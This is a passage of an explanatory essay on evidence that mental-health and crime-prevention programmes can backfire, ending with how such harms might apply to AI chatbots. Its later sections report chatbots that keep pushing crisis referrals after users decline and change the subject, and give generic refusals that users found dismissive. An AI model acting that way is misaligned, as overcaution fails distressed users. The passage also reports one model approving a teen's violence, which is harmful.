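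The evidence against Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM) is mixed. About a fifth of the pupils in the YAM analysis were in schools that never delivered it, and in schools that did, it seems to have reduced emotional difficulties at first. YAM pupils did slightly worse on one questionnaire at the later follow-up, but a separate economic analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of school-based interventions for well-being and mental health literacy*, found that they did, if anything, slightly better on a questionnaire about health-related quality of life at the same follow-up. The improvement was tiny, at 0.0055 of a year in full health, or about two days.

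INSPIRE's results for different groups are even harder to interpret. In primary schools, pupils with special educational needs or more symptoms at the start had more emotional difficulties over time if they did the mindfulness exercises. In secondary schools, pupils with earlier difficulties got some short-term benefit from the same exercises. Frequent mindfulness practice was associated with fewer difficulties in secondary schools and more in primary schools, and the reverse was true for relaxation. Age might explain one of these reversals, but a single explanation for all of them would be hard to trust.

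### How common are negative results?

In *Scoping review* (2025), Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues searched for controlled trials of school group programmes that taught mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains people to question unhelpful thoughts. They found 120 studies of 112 programmes. Ten programmes, or 9%, had at least one negative outcome, such as more anxiety or lower wellbeing. Researchers reported serious events such as suicidal thoughts in three programmes, but did not attribute any of these events to the programme.

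Negative outcomes were more common in the better studies. They appeared in five of the 15 studies with a low risk of bias (33%), four of the 30 with some concerns (13%) and two of the 75 with a high risk of bias (3%). This suggests that weak studies miss harm or don't report it.

The 33% is not the chance that a well-tested programme does harm overall, though, and it doesn't mean that a third of pupils are worse off. One negative outcome was enough for a study to count, even if the trial measured a dozen things and the rest were unchanged. Large, careful trials also tend to measure more outcomes and report them all. And two of the five studies are the main MYRIAD paper and its subgroup analysis, so there were only four separate trials.

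The review also lists which pupils did worse, and they have little in common:

- pupils at high risk of mental health problems, in MYRIAD;
- pupils with some symptoms of depression, in a small American trial;
- children eligible for free school meals, whose depression and anxiety rose by 0.25 standard deviations in an English trial;
- boys, who became more impulsive in a Canadian trial;
- 13- and 14-year-olds, but not 15- and 16-year-olds, in an Australian trial of mindfulness;
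- pupils with *low* levels of depression, in an earlier Australian trial, also of mindfulness.

The last finding is the opposite of the first, so anyone trying to protect the vulnerable pupils could not tell from this list whom to exclude.

All ten programmes with negative outcomes were universal. Guzman-Holst and colleagues see this as supporting doubts about teaching mental health to everyone, and they cite meta-analyses in which targeted programmes had larger benefits. But the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 112 programmes were universal.

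### An advertising campaign against drugs

A universal programme can be an advertising campaign instead of a lesson. Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress gave nearly $1 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which used advertising to discourage drug use. Hornik and colleagues evaluated the campaign in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (2008). They surveyed a nationally representative sample of young people four times, with 8,117 respondents in the first round and 5,126 in the last, and asked respondents how many of the adverts they had seen and whether they had used marijuana.

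Most of the analyses showed no effect, and the effects that did appear were unfavourable. Young people who had seen more adverts at one round were later less determined to avoid marijuana and more likely to think that others approved of it. Greater exposure at the third round also predicted starting marijuana by the fourth, although the lower end of the confidence interval was zero.

Because the adverts ran nationwide, Hornik and colleagues had no unexposed group. They could only compare people who had seen more adverts with people who had seen fewer, and adjust for other differences between them. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. They concluded that the campaign probably had no good effects and may have had delayed bad ones.

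*Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* describes a later study of the same adverts, which followed 2,993 adolescents for a year. Among those who had already used cannabis, the ones who thought well of the adverts went on to use less. There was no significant association among the large majority who had never used it. So a message sent to everyone may have been useful mainly to the minority who had already used cannabis, though people who like anti-drug adverts may already have been planning to stop.

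### A universal programme that reduced suicide attempts

The best evidence on the other side comes from SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), which tested three approaches to suicide prevention in one trial. Wasserman and colleagues reported it in *School-based suicide prevention programmes* (2015). They randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries, with 11,110 pupils whose median age was 15, to four groups:

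- In 45 schools, pupils took part in YAM, the programme that AWARE later tested in England.
- In 40 schools, teachers and other staff learned to recognise pupils at risk of suicide and guide them towards help.
- In 43 schools, professionals screened the pupils with a questionnaire, interviewed those who seemed at risk and referred them for care if necessary.
- In the remaining 40 schools, the comparison group, pupils only saw educational posters in their classrooms.

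In this framework, YAM is universal prevention and the screening is indicated prevention. Staff training also aims to find individuals in trouble, but it relies on adults who see them every day.

After three months, none of the three groups differed significantly from the comparison group. After a year, only the YAM group did. In that group, 14 pupils (0.70%) had attempted suicide for the first time, against 34 (1.51%) in the comparison group, a difference of about one attempt for every 120 pupils. The odds of an attempt were roughly half those in the comparison group, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.24 to 0.85. New cases of severe suicidal thoughts were also about half as common, at 0.75% against 1.37%. Nobody in the trial died by suicide.

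This fits Rose's case for protecting the whole population. Wasserman and colleagues excluded from their analysis anyone who had ever attempted suicide or recently had severe suicidal thoughts. YAM therefore seems to have prevented attempts among pupils whom a search for past attempts would not have identified.

The same exclusion limits what SEYLE can show about MYRIAD's worry, which concerns pupils who are already struggling, because SEYLE's main result leaves out those in the most danger. The numbers of attempts are also small and depend on what pupils reported. YAM was the only programme with a clear effect, but the trial does not establish that it was better than screening or staff training, because the researchers compared each programme with the posters.

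YAM prevented suicide attempts in SEYLE but increased emotional difficulties in AWARE. This may be partly because the English pupils in AWARE were a year or two younger, and many schools had changed since SEYLE began in 2009. AWARE's main questionnaires also covered mood and help-seeking, not suicide attempts, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A programme could make some pupils feel slightly worse and still stop a few from acting on suicidal thoughts, though it is unknown whether this happened.

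### Are the negative findings real?

Some of these unfavourable results are probably due to chance. Kuyken and colleagues made 62 comparisons across MYRIAD's two follow-ups. At the usual 5% threshold, about three should look significant by chance, and some of those should be favourable. Six were significant, all unfavourable. That looks like more than chance, but the outcomes overlap. A pupil who scores high for panic will often score high for obsessive-compulsive symptoms too, so one chance difference between the groups could appear several times.

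The MYRIAD subgroup result is weaker because Montero-Marin and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number, and they acknowledge that they got no more significant results than chance would produce. Another English trial, of cognitive behavioural lessons, found more depressive symptoms among high-risk pupils, but only after the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences.

AWARE is harder to dismiss. It was large, and the confidence intervals for the later increases in emotional difficulties exclude zero, though not by much. Deighton and colleagues compared both programmes with the same usual-practice schools, so the two results confirm each other less than they seem to. If pupils in those schools happened to do unusually well, both programmes would look harmful.

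Little is known about whether the harm lasts, because few trials follow pupils for much more than a year. In one Australian trial, the increase in anxiety and low mood shrank from 0.11 standard deviations after six months to 0.06 after twelve. For high-risk pupils in MYRIAD, however, the difference in depression was as large after a year as it was just after the lessons. In AWARE, the harm appeared only at the later follow-up, so a study that stopped at six months would have missed it. Short-lived distress therefore cannot fully explain the harm.

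Pupils may also have become more willing, or more able, to report symptoms without getting worse. A pupil who has just had six lessons about depression may recognise it in herself and answer the questionnaire differently. Several research teams have offered this explanation, and questionnaires alone cannot rule it out.

Changes in how pupils recognise and report symptoms do not easily explain some results. Teachers in MYRIAD also reported more emotional symptoms among pupils, although they knew which schools had the lessons and many did not return the questionnaire. Better knowledge of symptoms would not obviously make WISE Teens pupils report worse relationships with their parents. In interviews cited by Guzman-Holst and colleagues, some pupils said that mindfulness exercises made them dwell on negative thoughts or cry. That is more than a change in how they describe their feelings, but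 interviews cannot establish how many pupils are distressed or for how long. In SEYLE, greater willingness to report suicide attempts would have made YAM look worse, so it cannot explain the fall in attempts.

Pupils in a programme can also do worse than the comparison group because the programme replaced something that was helping them. About a quarter of MYRIAD classes had mindfulness in place of other social and emotional lessons, and WISE Teens pupils missed their usual health class. If the replaced lessons were helping, the programme would look harmful even if its own lessons had no effect.

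### How much harm is acceptable?

Foulkes and Stringaris argued in 2023 that universal programmes can harm some pupils, and that nobody should assume a programme is better than nothing. (Foulkes also co-wrote the scoping review.) A published reply, *Do good*, accepts that this harm is possible but objects that almost every intervention makes somebody worse. It argues that the test should be whether an intervention does far more good than harm. Most young people with a mental illness get no treatment, especially in poorer countries, and group programmes in schools are a cheap way to reach millions of them.

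To reduce the risk, *Do good* also proposes teaching pupils what to do about the symptoms they learn to recognise. Some programmes, such as Shamiri in Kenya, teach useful skills without discussing symptoms or disorders at all. The reply's own figures are less helpful to its case. In Kenyan research on universal programmes, about 12% of participants got reliably worse on depression and a similar share on anxiety. According to *Do good*, these rates are lower than earlier estimates for people in clinical care. But without the rates for pupils who had no programme, we can't tell how much of the worsening the programmes caused. The authors work with the Shamiri Institute, a non-profit that develops such programmes.

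Universal programmes reach so many pupils that even small harms and benefits matter. The National Elf Service cites a simulation of a universal programme with a harmful effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The programme would push 22 more pupils over the threshold for an emotional disorder in an average secondary school, and about 63,000 across the UK's state schools. A benefit of the same size would presumably help a similar number, which is why *Do good* is reluctant to give up on universal programmes.

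The two sides are closer than they seem on the principle that benefits should be weighed against harms. MYRIAD fails the test in *Do good* because it had no measurable benefit on its main outcomes to outweigh even a small harm. YAM passes it in SEYLE, at least for the pupils in the analysis, but has not passed it in England. The sides still differ on what to do before there is enough evidence to judge a programme. Foulkes and Stringaris have the stronger case here, because pupils can rarely opt out of a lesson, and even a useless lesson takes time from something else.

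None of these programmes is much like a helpline number under a chatbot's answer, which takes a second to read, so the trials are poor evidence that such a message does harm. They give more reason to doubt that a protective measure is safe just because its designers meant well or the average user seems unaffected.

Guzman-Holst and colleagues suggest giving some pupils an intensive programme and others nothing beyond their normal lessons, depending on their needs, instead of giving everyone a mild programme. They knew of no research that had tested this approach for mental health in schools. Someone would also have to decide which pupils need the help.

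## Can singling people out for help harm them?

It can, and some of the best-known failures in prevention research were programmes for people identified as at risk. But other targeted programmes work better than universal ones, and asking people directly about suicide seems to be safe, though many helpers worry about doing so.

### Counselling for boys in Massachusetts

In 1935 Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, began recruiting boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville. He wanted to know whether a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of crime. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred boys who played truant, stole or had tantrums. Cabot's team also recruited a similar number of average boys, so that joining the study would not label anyone a delinquent.

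*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched the boys into 325 pairs on 142 variables, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and how a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get the programme. Counsellors then visited each boy chosen about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their parents. The other boys got no special help.

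Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. Two thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) recounts that the records McCord collected did not support this.

| McCord's follow-up in the 1970s | Counselled | Not counselled |
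|---|---|---|
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job, among men who answered | 29% | 43% |
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Had been treated for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Had been in a mental hospital for another illness | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Equal numbers of men in the two groups had been convicted of a crime. Among those who had died, the counselled men had died six years earlier on average. More of the counselled men also reported alcoholism and stress-related illness, though fewer than half of the men in each group returned the questionnaire. McCord examined many outcomes and found harm in only some of them, but every clear difference went against the programme.

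Later researchers found a flaw that may explain part of this. In 1941 and 1942 the staff cut the number of pairs to 253 to reduce their workload and save petrol. According to Gottfredson, they dropped about 60 pairs because the counselled boy was doing well and had few needs. His match was dropped too, but nobody had checked whether the match was also doing well. This removed some of the most promising boys from the counselled group and a more ordinary mixture from the comparison group. Of the boys who remained, those in the comparison group had started out slightly better on 19 of 20 characteristics. Police and court records for all 325 original pairs, which avoid this problem, showed only a slight disadvantage for the counselled boys.

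Welsh and colleagues followed the men into old age. By the end of 2017, 231 of the 253 counselled men and 215 of the 253 men in the comparison group had died. Eighteen counselled men had died before 40, against 14 in the comparison group. None of the differences in mortality was statistically significant, and they concluded that the earlier effect on mortality had not persisted. Their results do not rule out harm, however, because the estimated death rate was 18% higher among the counselled men, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher, and the follow-up did not cover crime.

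It is also unclear which boys the counselling harmed, if any. Helen Witmer, who evaluated the programme in its early years, thought that boys with other support in their lives had benefited and that many of the most troubled boys had got worse. McCord looked for a similar pattern thirty years later and found none.

Gottfredson found both benefit and harm in her own programme, which ran in schools in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early 1980s. Her team randomly assigned 1,161 pupils with academic or behaviour problems to individual counselling and tutoring, or to a comparison group. Among final-year pupils, 76% of those who got help graduated, against 42% of the comparison group. Yet the helped pupils reported more involvement with drugs. In one school this difference was half a standard deviation, and 30% of the helped pupils left school early, against 17% of the comparison group. The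 staff at that school saw their pupils least often and could not describe the principles they were supposed to follow.

### Prison visits

Scared Straight and similar American programmes take teenagers who have broken the law, or seem likely to, into a prison to see the conditions and meet inmates. The visit is meant to deter them from crime.

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, in *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, found nine trials that compared prison visits for teenagers with no programme. The trials took place in eight US states between 1967 and 1992 and had 946 participants, almost all of them male. Seven of the trials reported offending from official records. In the pooled results of those seven, the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high among teenagers who had visited a prison (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36).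 If 40% of teenagers would have offended without a visit, this odds ratio means that about 53% would offend after one.

The result does not depend on the weakest trials. Leaving out a trial with poor randomisation gave an odds ratio of 1.47, and leaving out one that lost many participants gave 1.96. Both confidence intervals still excluded 1. The trials are old, and the pooled figure covers only the first follow-up and only offences that reached the authorities. Even so, this is stronger evidence of harm than anything from Cambridge and Somerville, because it comes from several separate randomised trials. Petrosino and colleagues found no new trials when they updated their 2002 review, although the visits were still going on.

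### Bringing troubled teenagers together

In *When interventions harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) argued from two experiments that a programme that groups high-risk teenagers together can make their behaviour worse, because they may encourage one another to misbehave.

In Cabot's programme, about half of the counselled boys went to summer camp. Those who went once did no worse than their uncounselled matches, but among those who went more than once, bad outcomes outnumbered those of their matches by 10 to 1. The coin toss that assigned boys to counselling did not decide who went to camp, so counsellors may have sent boys who were already struggling. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2023) note in *Cohort Profile* that McCord and her colleagues later acknowledged that selection could have biased the result.

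The other experiment was the Adolescent Transitions Program, which offered group sessions to teenagers, to their parents or to both. A year later, teachers, but not parents, reported more behaviour problems among teenagers from the teenage-only groups than in the comparison group. Just after the programme, teenagers who had been in groups also reported more smoking. Breath tests also suggested more smoking, but the difference was not statistically significant.

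Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, were not convinced by either experiment. They noted that the researchers had formed their hypothesis about the Adolescent Transitions Program after seeing the data, that several results were only marginally significant, and that part of the comparison group was not randomly assigned. They also doubted that an hour of group therapy could add much peer influence, because teenagers at risk of delinquency already spend so much time with friends who break rules.

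Weiss and colleagues then tested the idea that grouping does harm on 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems, which contained 115 treatment groups. Treatments that used peer groups had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, against 0.68 for those that did not. They were also less likely to have a negative result (8% against 12%). Of 18 statistical tests, 17 did not support the idea. Weiss and colleagues also looked separately at the studies where harm seemed most likely, in which every group member was aged 10 to 14 and had a history of aggression or delinquency. The average benefit there was 0.52, and one result in 11 was negative.

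This is good evidence against a general rule that grouping troubled teenagers harms them. It is weaker evidence about loosely run groups, because 87% of the group treatments used behavioural methods such as training in social skills. Only six of the groups mixed teenagers with and without conduct problems, so the comparison between mixed and unmixed groups was weak. There were also signs that some studies with poor results had never been published. Weiss and colleagues add that a summer camp cannot cause iatrogenic harm because it is not a treatment, but this is only a point about the word "iatrogenic", since a boy who comes home from camp worse off has still been harmed.

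Help can also do harm without putting people in groups. Weiss and colleagues describe a 1970s trial in which a juvenile court randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer mentor, a volunteer tutor, group counselling led by a volunteer, or ordinary probation. Each of the three volunteer programmes, including the two that involved no group, did worse than ordinary probation on one of the four measures of offending. The volunteers had no formal training and had attended only two preparatory meetings.

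A larger meta-analysis of delinquency programmes by Mark Lipsey, which Weiss and colleagues also discuss, found that group counselling had positive effects on average. The programmes with negative average effects were vocational training and deterrence, which is the idea behind the prison visits.

### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is usually a single session soon after a frightening event, such as a car crash or an assault. A helper asks the person to describe what happened and what they thought and felt, then explains that strong reactions are normal. It is meant to reduce distress and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. Debriefing grew out of efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. Some British police forces and some banks in Britain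 and Australia made it compulsory for staff.

Giving help to everyone who has been through a traumatic event is selective prevention. Most people who have symptoms in the first weeks afterwards recover without treatment.

Suzanna Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials of single-session debriefing in a Cochrane systematic review, *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*. Most of the trials were of poor quality. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce depression or anxiety. Six to thirteen months later, debriefed people had slightly more severe PTSD symptoms than those who had not been debriefed (0.26 standard deviations, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). At earlier and later follow-ups, the differences were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

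Much of the concern about harm comes from two British hospital trials. In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to debriefing or no intervention. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. But the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, and both predicted a worse outcome, so the true effect of debriefing was probably smaller than the difference between these percentages.

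Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed 61 of 106 crash survivors for three years. Half of them had received an hour of debriefing in hospital, mostly within two days of the crash. Debriefing made no difference to trauma symptoms in patients with little early distress. In the top quarter for early distress, patients who were not debriefed recovered, but debriefed patients still had symptoms three years later.

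A planner would most want to avoid this subgroup harm because it fell on the people who seemed to need help most, but the finding comes from roughly 17 people. By chance, the debriefed patients in this subgroup had more severe injuries. When Mayou and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference became weaker but did not disappear. In the trial as a whole, 20% of debriefed patients reported major chronic health problems after three years, compared with 3% of the others. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to explain that difference. Del Mar (2002), in *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?*, notes that the debriefed group had spent a median of eight days in hospital and the comparison group four, which might account for some of the results.

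A later trial in Amsterdam tested the parts of a debriefing separately. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, randomly assigned 236 survivors of assaults and accidents to one of three groups about two weeks after the event. One group relived the event and its emotions in detail. Another went through the facts and their symptoms and got advice on coping, without reliving the emotions. The third had no debriefing. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

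The exception was people who were already very tense, with at least two of five symptoms of hyperarousal, such as being easily startled. Six weeks later, those whose debriefing had them relive their emotions had more PTSD symptoms than similar people who had no debriefing. Those given the educational version did not, and at six months neither group differed from the people who had no debriefing.

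Two trials suggest that debriefing is worse for people in greater distress, but they link the harm to different symptoms. Mayou and colleagues defined distress by intrusive memories and avoidance. Sijbrandij and colleagues tested those symptoms too, but found extra harm only in people with hyperarousal. The evidence that debriefing has no general benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it harms distressed people.

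It is also enough to settle the policy, because a measure that takes time, stirs up painful memories and does not help isn't worth offering. Suzanna Rose and colleagues called for an end to compulsory debriefing. NICE tells clinicians in England not to offer psychologically focused debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. It reviewed its PTSD guideline in April 2025 and found no new evidence that affected the recommendations. For people with some symptoms in the first month, NICE suggests monitoring and arranging another contact. It says people with acute stress disorder, a severe early reaction, should be offered individual trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy.

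Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from programmes of several sessions, but the evidence was too uncertain for them to recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to trauma.

### Asking about suicide

If talking about a crash can make a distressed person worse, asking about suicide might seem even riskier. Many people have worried that asking could give someone the idea.

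Gould, Marrocco and colleagues tested whether asking students about suicide harms them in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned classes to a questionnaire with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, every student answered a questionnaire that included those questions. Distress was about the same in both groups, right after the first questionnaire and two days later. Of the students asked about suicide the first time, 4.7% reported having suicidal thoughts since the first questionnaire, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference well within chance.

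Gould and colleagues also looked at the students most likely to be hurt, those with depression, a drug or alcohol problem or a past suicide attempt. Those who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than those who had not. Among depressed students, those who had been asked were less distressed, and among students with a past attempt, they were less suicidal. These benefits are subgroup findings, so they need the same caution as the subgroup harms in the debriefing trials.

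Later reviews agree that asking about suicide is safe. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults. Asking did not significantly increase suicidal thoughts in any of them. Co-author Simon Wessely had also worked on the Cochrane review of debriefing, so he was unlikely to assume that talking is always harmless. A 2018 meta-analysis by DeCou and Schumann also found no significant harm.

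The evidence has limits. Two days is a short follow-up, and a study of a few thousand people cannot rule out a rare bad reaction. In most of these studies, researchers planned how to ask the questions and arranged help in advance for anyone who needed it. It is also easier to show that a question is harmless than that it saves lives. In SEYLE, the European school trial, screening did not significantly reduce suicide attempts.

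The World Health Organization's *mhGAP Intervention Guide* (2016), written for health workers who are not mental health specialists, says that asking about self-harm does not provoke it, and tells them to ask people with mental health conditions directly. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise routine screening for suicide risk in primary care because there is too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. A clinician can consistently accept both positions by asking freely when there is a reason to, but not asking everyone routinely.

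### Preventing depression

Programmes to prevent depression allow the most direct comparison of the three tiers, because researchers have tested similar lessons, mostly based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in each. In *The Prevention of Depressive Symptoms in Children and Adolescents* (2006), Horowitz and Garber pooled 30 trials and reported the average benefit for each tier in standard deviations.

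| Tier | Just after the programme | At a later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Selective | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Indicated | 0.23 | 0.31 |

A larger effect per person does not always mean a larger total benefit. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 200 of them at raised risk, a universal programme would produce a total benefit of 1,000 × 0.12, or 120, just after it ended, and a selective one only 200 × 0.30, or 60. Geoffrey Rose's argument for treating the whole population works in cases like this. By the later follow-up, however, the universal total would have shrunk to 20, while the selective total would be 68. The universal programme would also take about five times as many hours of pupils' time.

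Newer reviews still find an advantage for targeted programmes. Werner-Seidler and colleagues pooled 118 school trials in 2021 and found significantly larger effects on depression for pupils chosen because of risk factors or symptoms. This may be partly because pupils with few symptoms have little room to improve.

Some of the benefit may also come from the attention itself. In a 2016 Cochrane review, Hetrick and colleagues compared programmes with an "attention placebo", a similar amount of contact without the active lessons. Universal programmes did no better than this. Targeted programmes had larger effects, and the pupils singled out for them got better on average. But researchers had seldom compared targeted programmes with an attention placebo, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the lessons.

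### What separates the harmful programmes from the others

Selecting people by risk cannot be the main cause of harm, because depression programmes also do it and work better as a result. Length does not explain the difference either, since the Massachusetts counselling lasted for years and debriefing takes an hour. The satisfaction of the helpers or the people they help does not explain it either. Most of the counselled men who answered McCord thought they had benefited, and in each of the Charleston schools most teachers believed Gottfredson's programme had improved discipline.

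What people go through after being chosen seems to matter more. Prison visits are meant to frighten teenagers, and emotional debriefing has people relive a recent shock in detail, whether or not they have symptoms that need treating. The depression programmes teach skills for a problem participants have or are likely to get. Someone asked about suicide has to do very little, and can answer briefly or say no. Training and supervision may matter too, judging by the juvenile court's volunteers and the worst of the Charleston schools, but neither study was designed to test that.

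These comparisons are between very different programmes, so they are suggestive at best. The Amsterdam trial is more informative. Sijbrandij and colleagues gave similar groups of people two kinds of session of the same length, and only the kind that had people relive their emotions made the most agitated participants worse. Talking about trauma is not always harmful, though. The therapy that NICE recommends for acute stress disorder also deals with the memory of the event, but over several sessions, with a trained therapist, and for people who already have serious symptoms.

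None of these trials involved chatbots. If the results carry over, an assistant that notices distress has more reason to ask directly about suicidal thoughts than to encourage someone to describe in detail an accident from the night before.

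## Why does protection backfire, and could it happen with an assistant?

Trials can show that a programme did harm, but they seldom show why. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, each of which operates only under certain conditions. For example, teenagers in a group can encourage one another to break rules, but someone using a chatbot alone has no group. Checking whether such conditions hold for an assistant helps us judge which harms might carry over from human programmes, but it can't replace evidence about assistants themselves, which is still limited.

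### Dark logic

Planners of a health programme often draw up a logic model, which sets out the steps by which they expect its activities to produce a benefit. In 2015 the public health researcher Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed that planners also draw up a "dark logic model", which sets out how the same activities could cause harm. One of their examples was an English youth work programme whose aims included reducing teenage pregnancy. Young women who took part reported more pregnancies than those in the comparison group.

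To build such a model, Bonell and colleagues recommend theorising about how people in a given setting might respond, comparing similar programmes, and asking people with local knowledge how the plan could go wrong. Evaluators then know which harms to measure, and which steps leading to those harms.

One example is the helpline banner that an assistant shows when it detects despair. In the ordinary logic model, a suicidal user sees the number, calls it and gets help. In a dark version, a user who has had a bad week sees the number and concludes that the assistant doesn't want to hear about it. She stops mentioning her feelings, so nothing picks up the signs when she is in real danger a year later.

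A dark logic model is a set of guesses, and anyone can draw a path from almost any measure to a disaster. Each path therefore needs evidence that the mechanism exists and a reason to think the conditions it requires are present.

### Dwelling on distress

Help can keep people's attention on painful thoughts without resolving them. Some pupils said that mindfulness lessons did this, and the Amsterdam debriefing trial suggests a similar effect, since reliving the emotions made the most agitated people worse for a while. For this to happen, the help must lead someone to think about their distress for longer, or in more detail, than they otherwise would.

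A private conversation can easily meet it, because an assistant is available all night and doesn't get bored. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 44% had used it to vent. An advocate interviewed for the paper, who runs a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder, warned that asking for reassurance is a common compulsion and that a chatbot can feed it by answering every time.

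*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or about their hobbies. Straight afterwards, the people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group (by 0.09 on a combined score), but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. The initial difference may mean only that talking about hobbies cheers people up.

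Safeguards can also prolong a painful topic. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 91% of its replies after the change of subject. The studies that found it safe to ask about suicide did not test repeated questioning like this. It might be right for someone who has just said they intend to act and exhausting for someone who had a passing thought, but nobody has measured its effect on either.

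### Unhappiness as illness, and labels

Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the "prevalence inflation hypothesis" in 2023 to explain why reported mental health problems had risen along with efforts to raise awareness of them. They think these efforts help some people recognise a real problem they would have overlooked, but lead others to interpret milder distress as a disorder, and that this interpretation can be self-fulfilling. A girl who is nervous about speaking in class learns to say she has anxiety, comes to see herself as an anxious person, avoids speaking and becomes more nervous.

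The AWARE trial's later results fit this idea, but they fit equally well with pupils getting better at reporting what they already felt. Foulkes and Andrews proposed the idea as a hypothesis that researchers should test.

This mechanism requires someone to describe a trouble as an illness when it would have passed on its own, and the person who has it to adopt that description. An assistant could do this more effectively than a lesson, because it can apply the label to the user's own story. It could also do the opposite and tell the girl that most people dread speaking in class. Even without naming an illness, an assistant can suggest that something is seriously wrong by adding a crisis number when a user mentions a bad week.

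Labels also affect people by changing how others treat them. If teachers know that a boy is on a list of likely delinquents, they may expect trouble from him and treat him accordingly, which is the kind of labelling Cabot tried to avoid. This mostly doesn't happen in a private conversation with an assistant, because nobody else sees it. It can still happen if the assistant alerts a parent or a nominated contact, and perhaps also if ChatGPT's safety notes about earlier conversations make its later replies more cautious.

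### Skills and advice without support

Some programmes make people more aware of a problem, or teach them a technique, and then give them no further help when the technique doesn't work. Most pupils in MYRIAD and WISE Teens, for example, did not practise regularly at home.

An assistant is better placed than a school in one respect, because a user can come back at three in the morning, say that a breathing exercise failed and get another suggestion. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 22% of respondents used a coping skill that the chatbot had suggested.

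Crisis referral is more prone to this problem, because a frightened person has to ring a stranger, usually without help. Nepal and colleagues examined 8,818 replies in which a chatbot kept urging outside help after the user had declined it. The chatbot asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examined how people experience refusals in mental health conversations. Many users described generic advice to seek professional help as dismissive or out of reach, and some disabled participants found standard wellness tips upsetting. The mental health professionals in the study generally supported referrals, but agreed that referrals should suit the person's circumstances.

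### Influence among peers

Peers can reward talk of breaking rules with laughter and attention, although Weiss and colleagues doubted that this generally makes group programmes harmful. A private conversation with an assistant includes no peers, but they might reward such talk in a chat that several troubled teenagers share with the same assistant.

Approval can also come from a single listener. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models reply to simulated users in crisis. One user, a teenage girl, wrote that she had shoved her father into a table and he had gone quiet. Google's Gemma 3 praised her for defending herself, while GPT-5 treated the situation as a possible medical emergency and told her to call for help. Gemma's reply was an attempt at emotional support, but it gave her approval for the shove, as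 a bad peer group would.

### Interrupted recovery

Debriefing may disrupt natural recovery by bringing back the memory while people are still calming down, or by leading them to expect symptoms. This can happen only if help comes during recovery and changes its course.

A user can describe a car crash to an assistant from the side of the road, sooner than any debriefing team could arrive. An assistant that asks for every detail and feeling meets the condition, but one that asks whether anyone is hurt and whether someone can collect the user probably doesn't. The user is also free to stop, unlike a police officer whose employer requires debriefing.

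### Displacement of better help

A programme can also do harm by replacing something useful, as may have happened in MYRIAD. This happens only if better help existed and the person would have used it.

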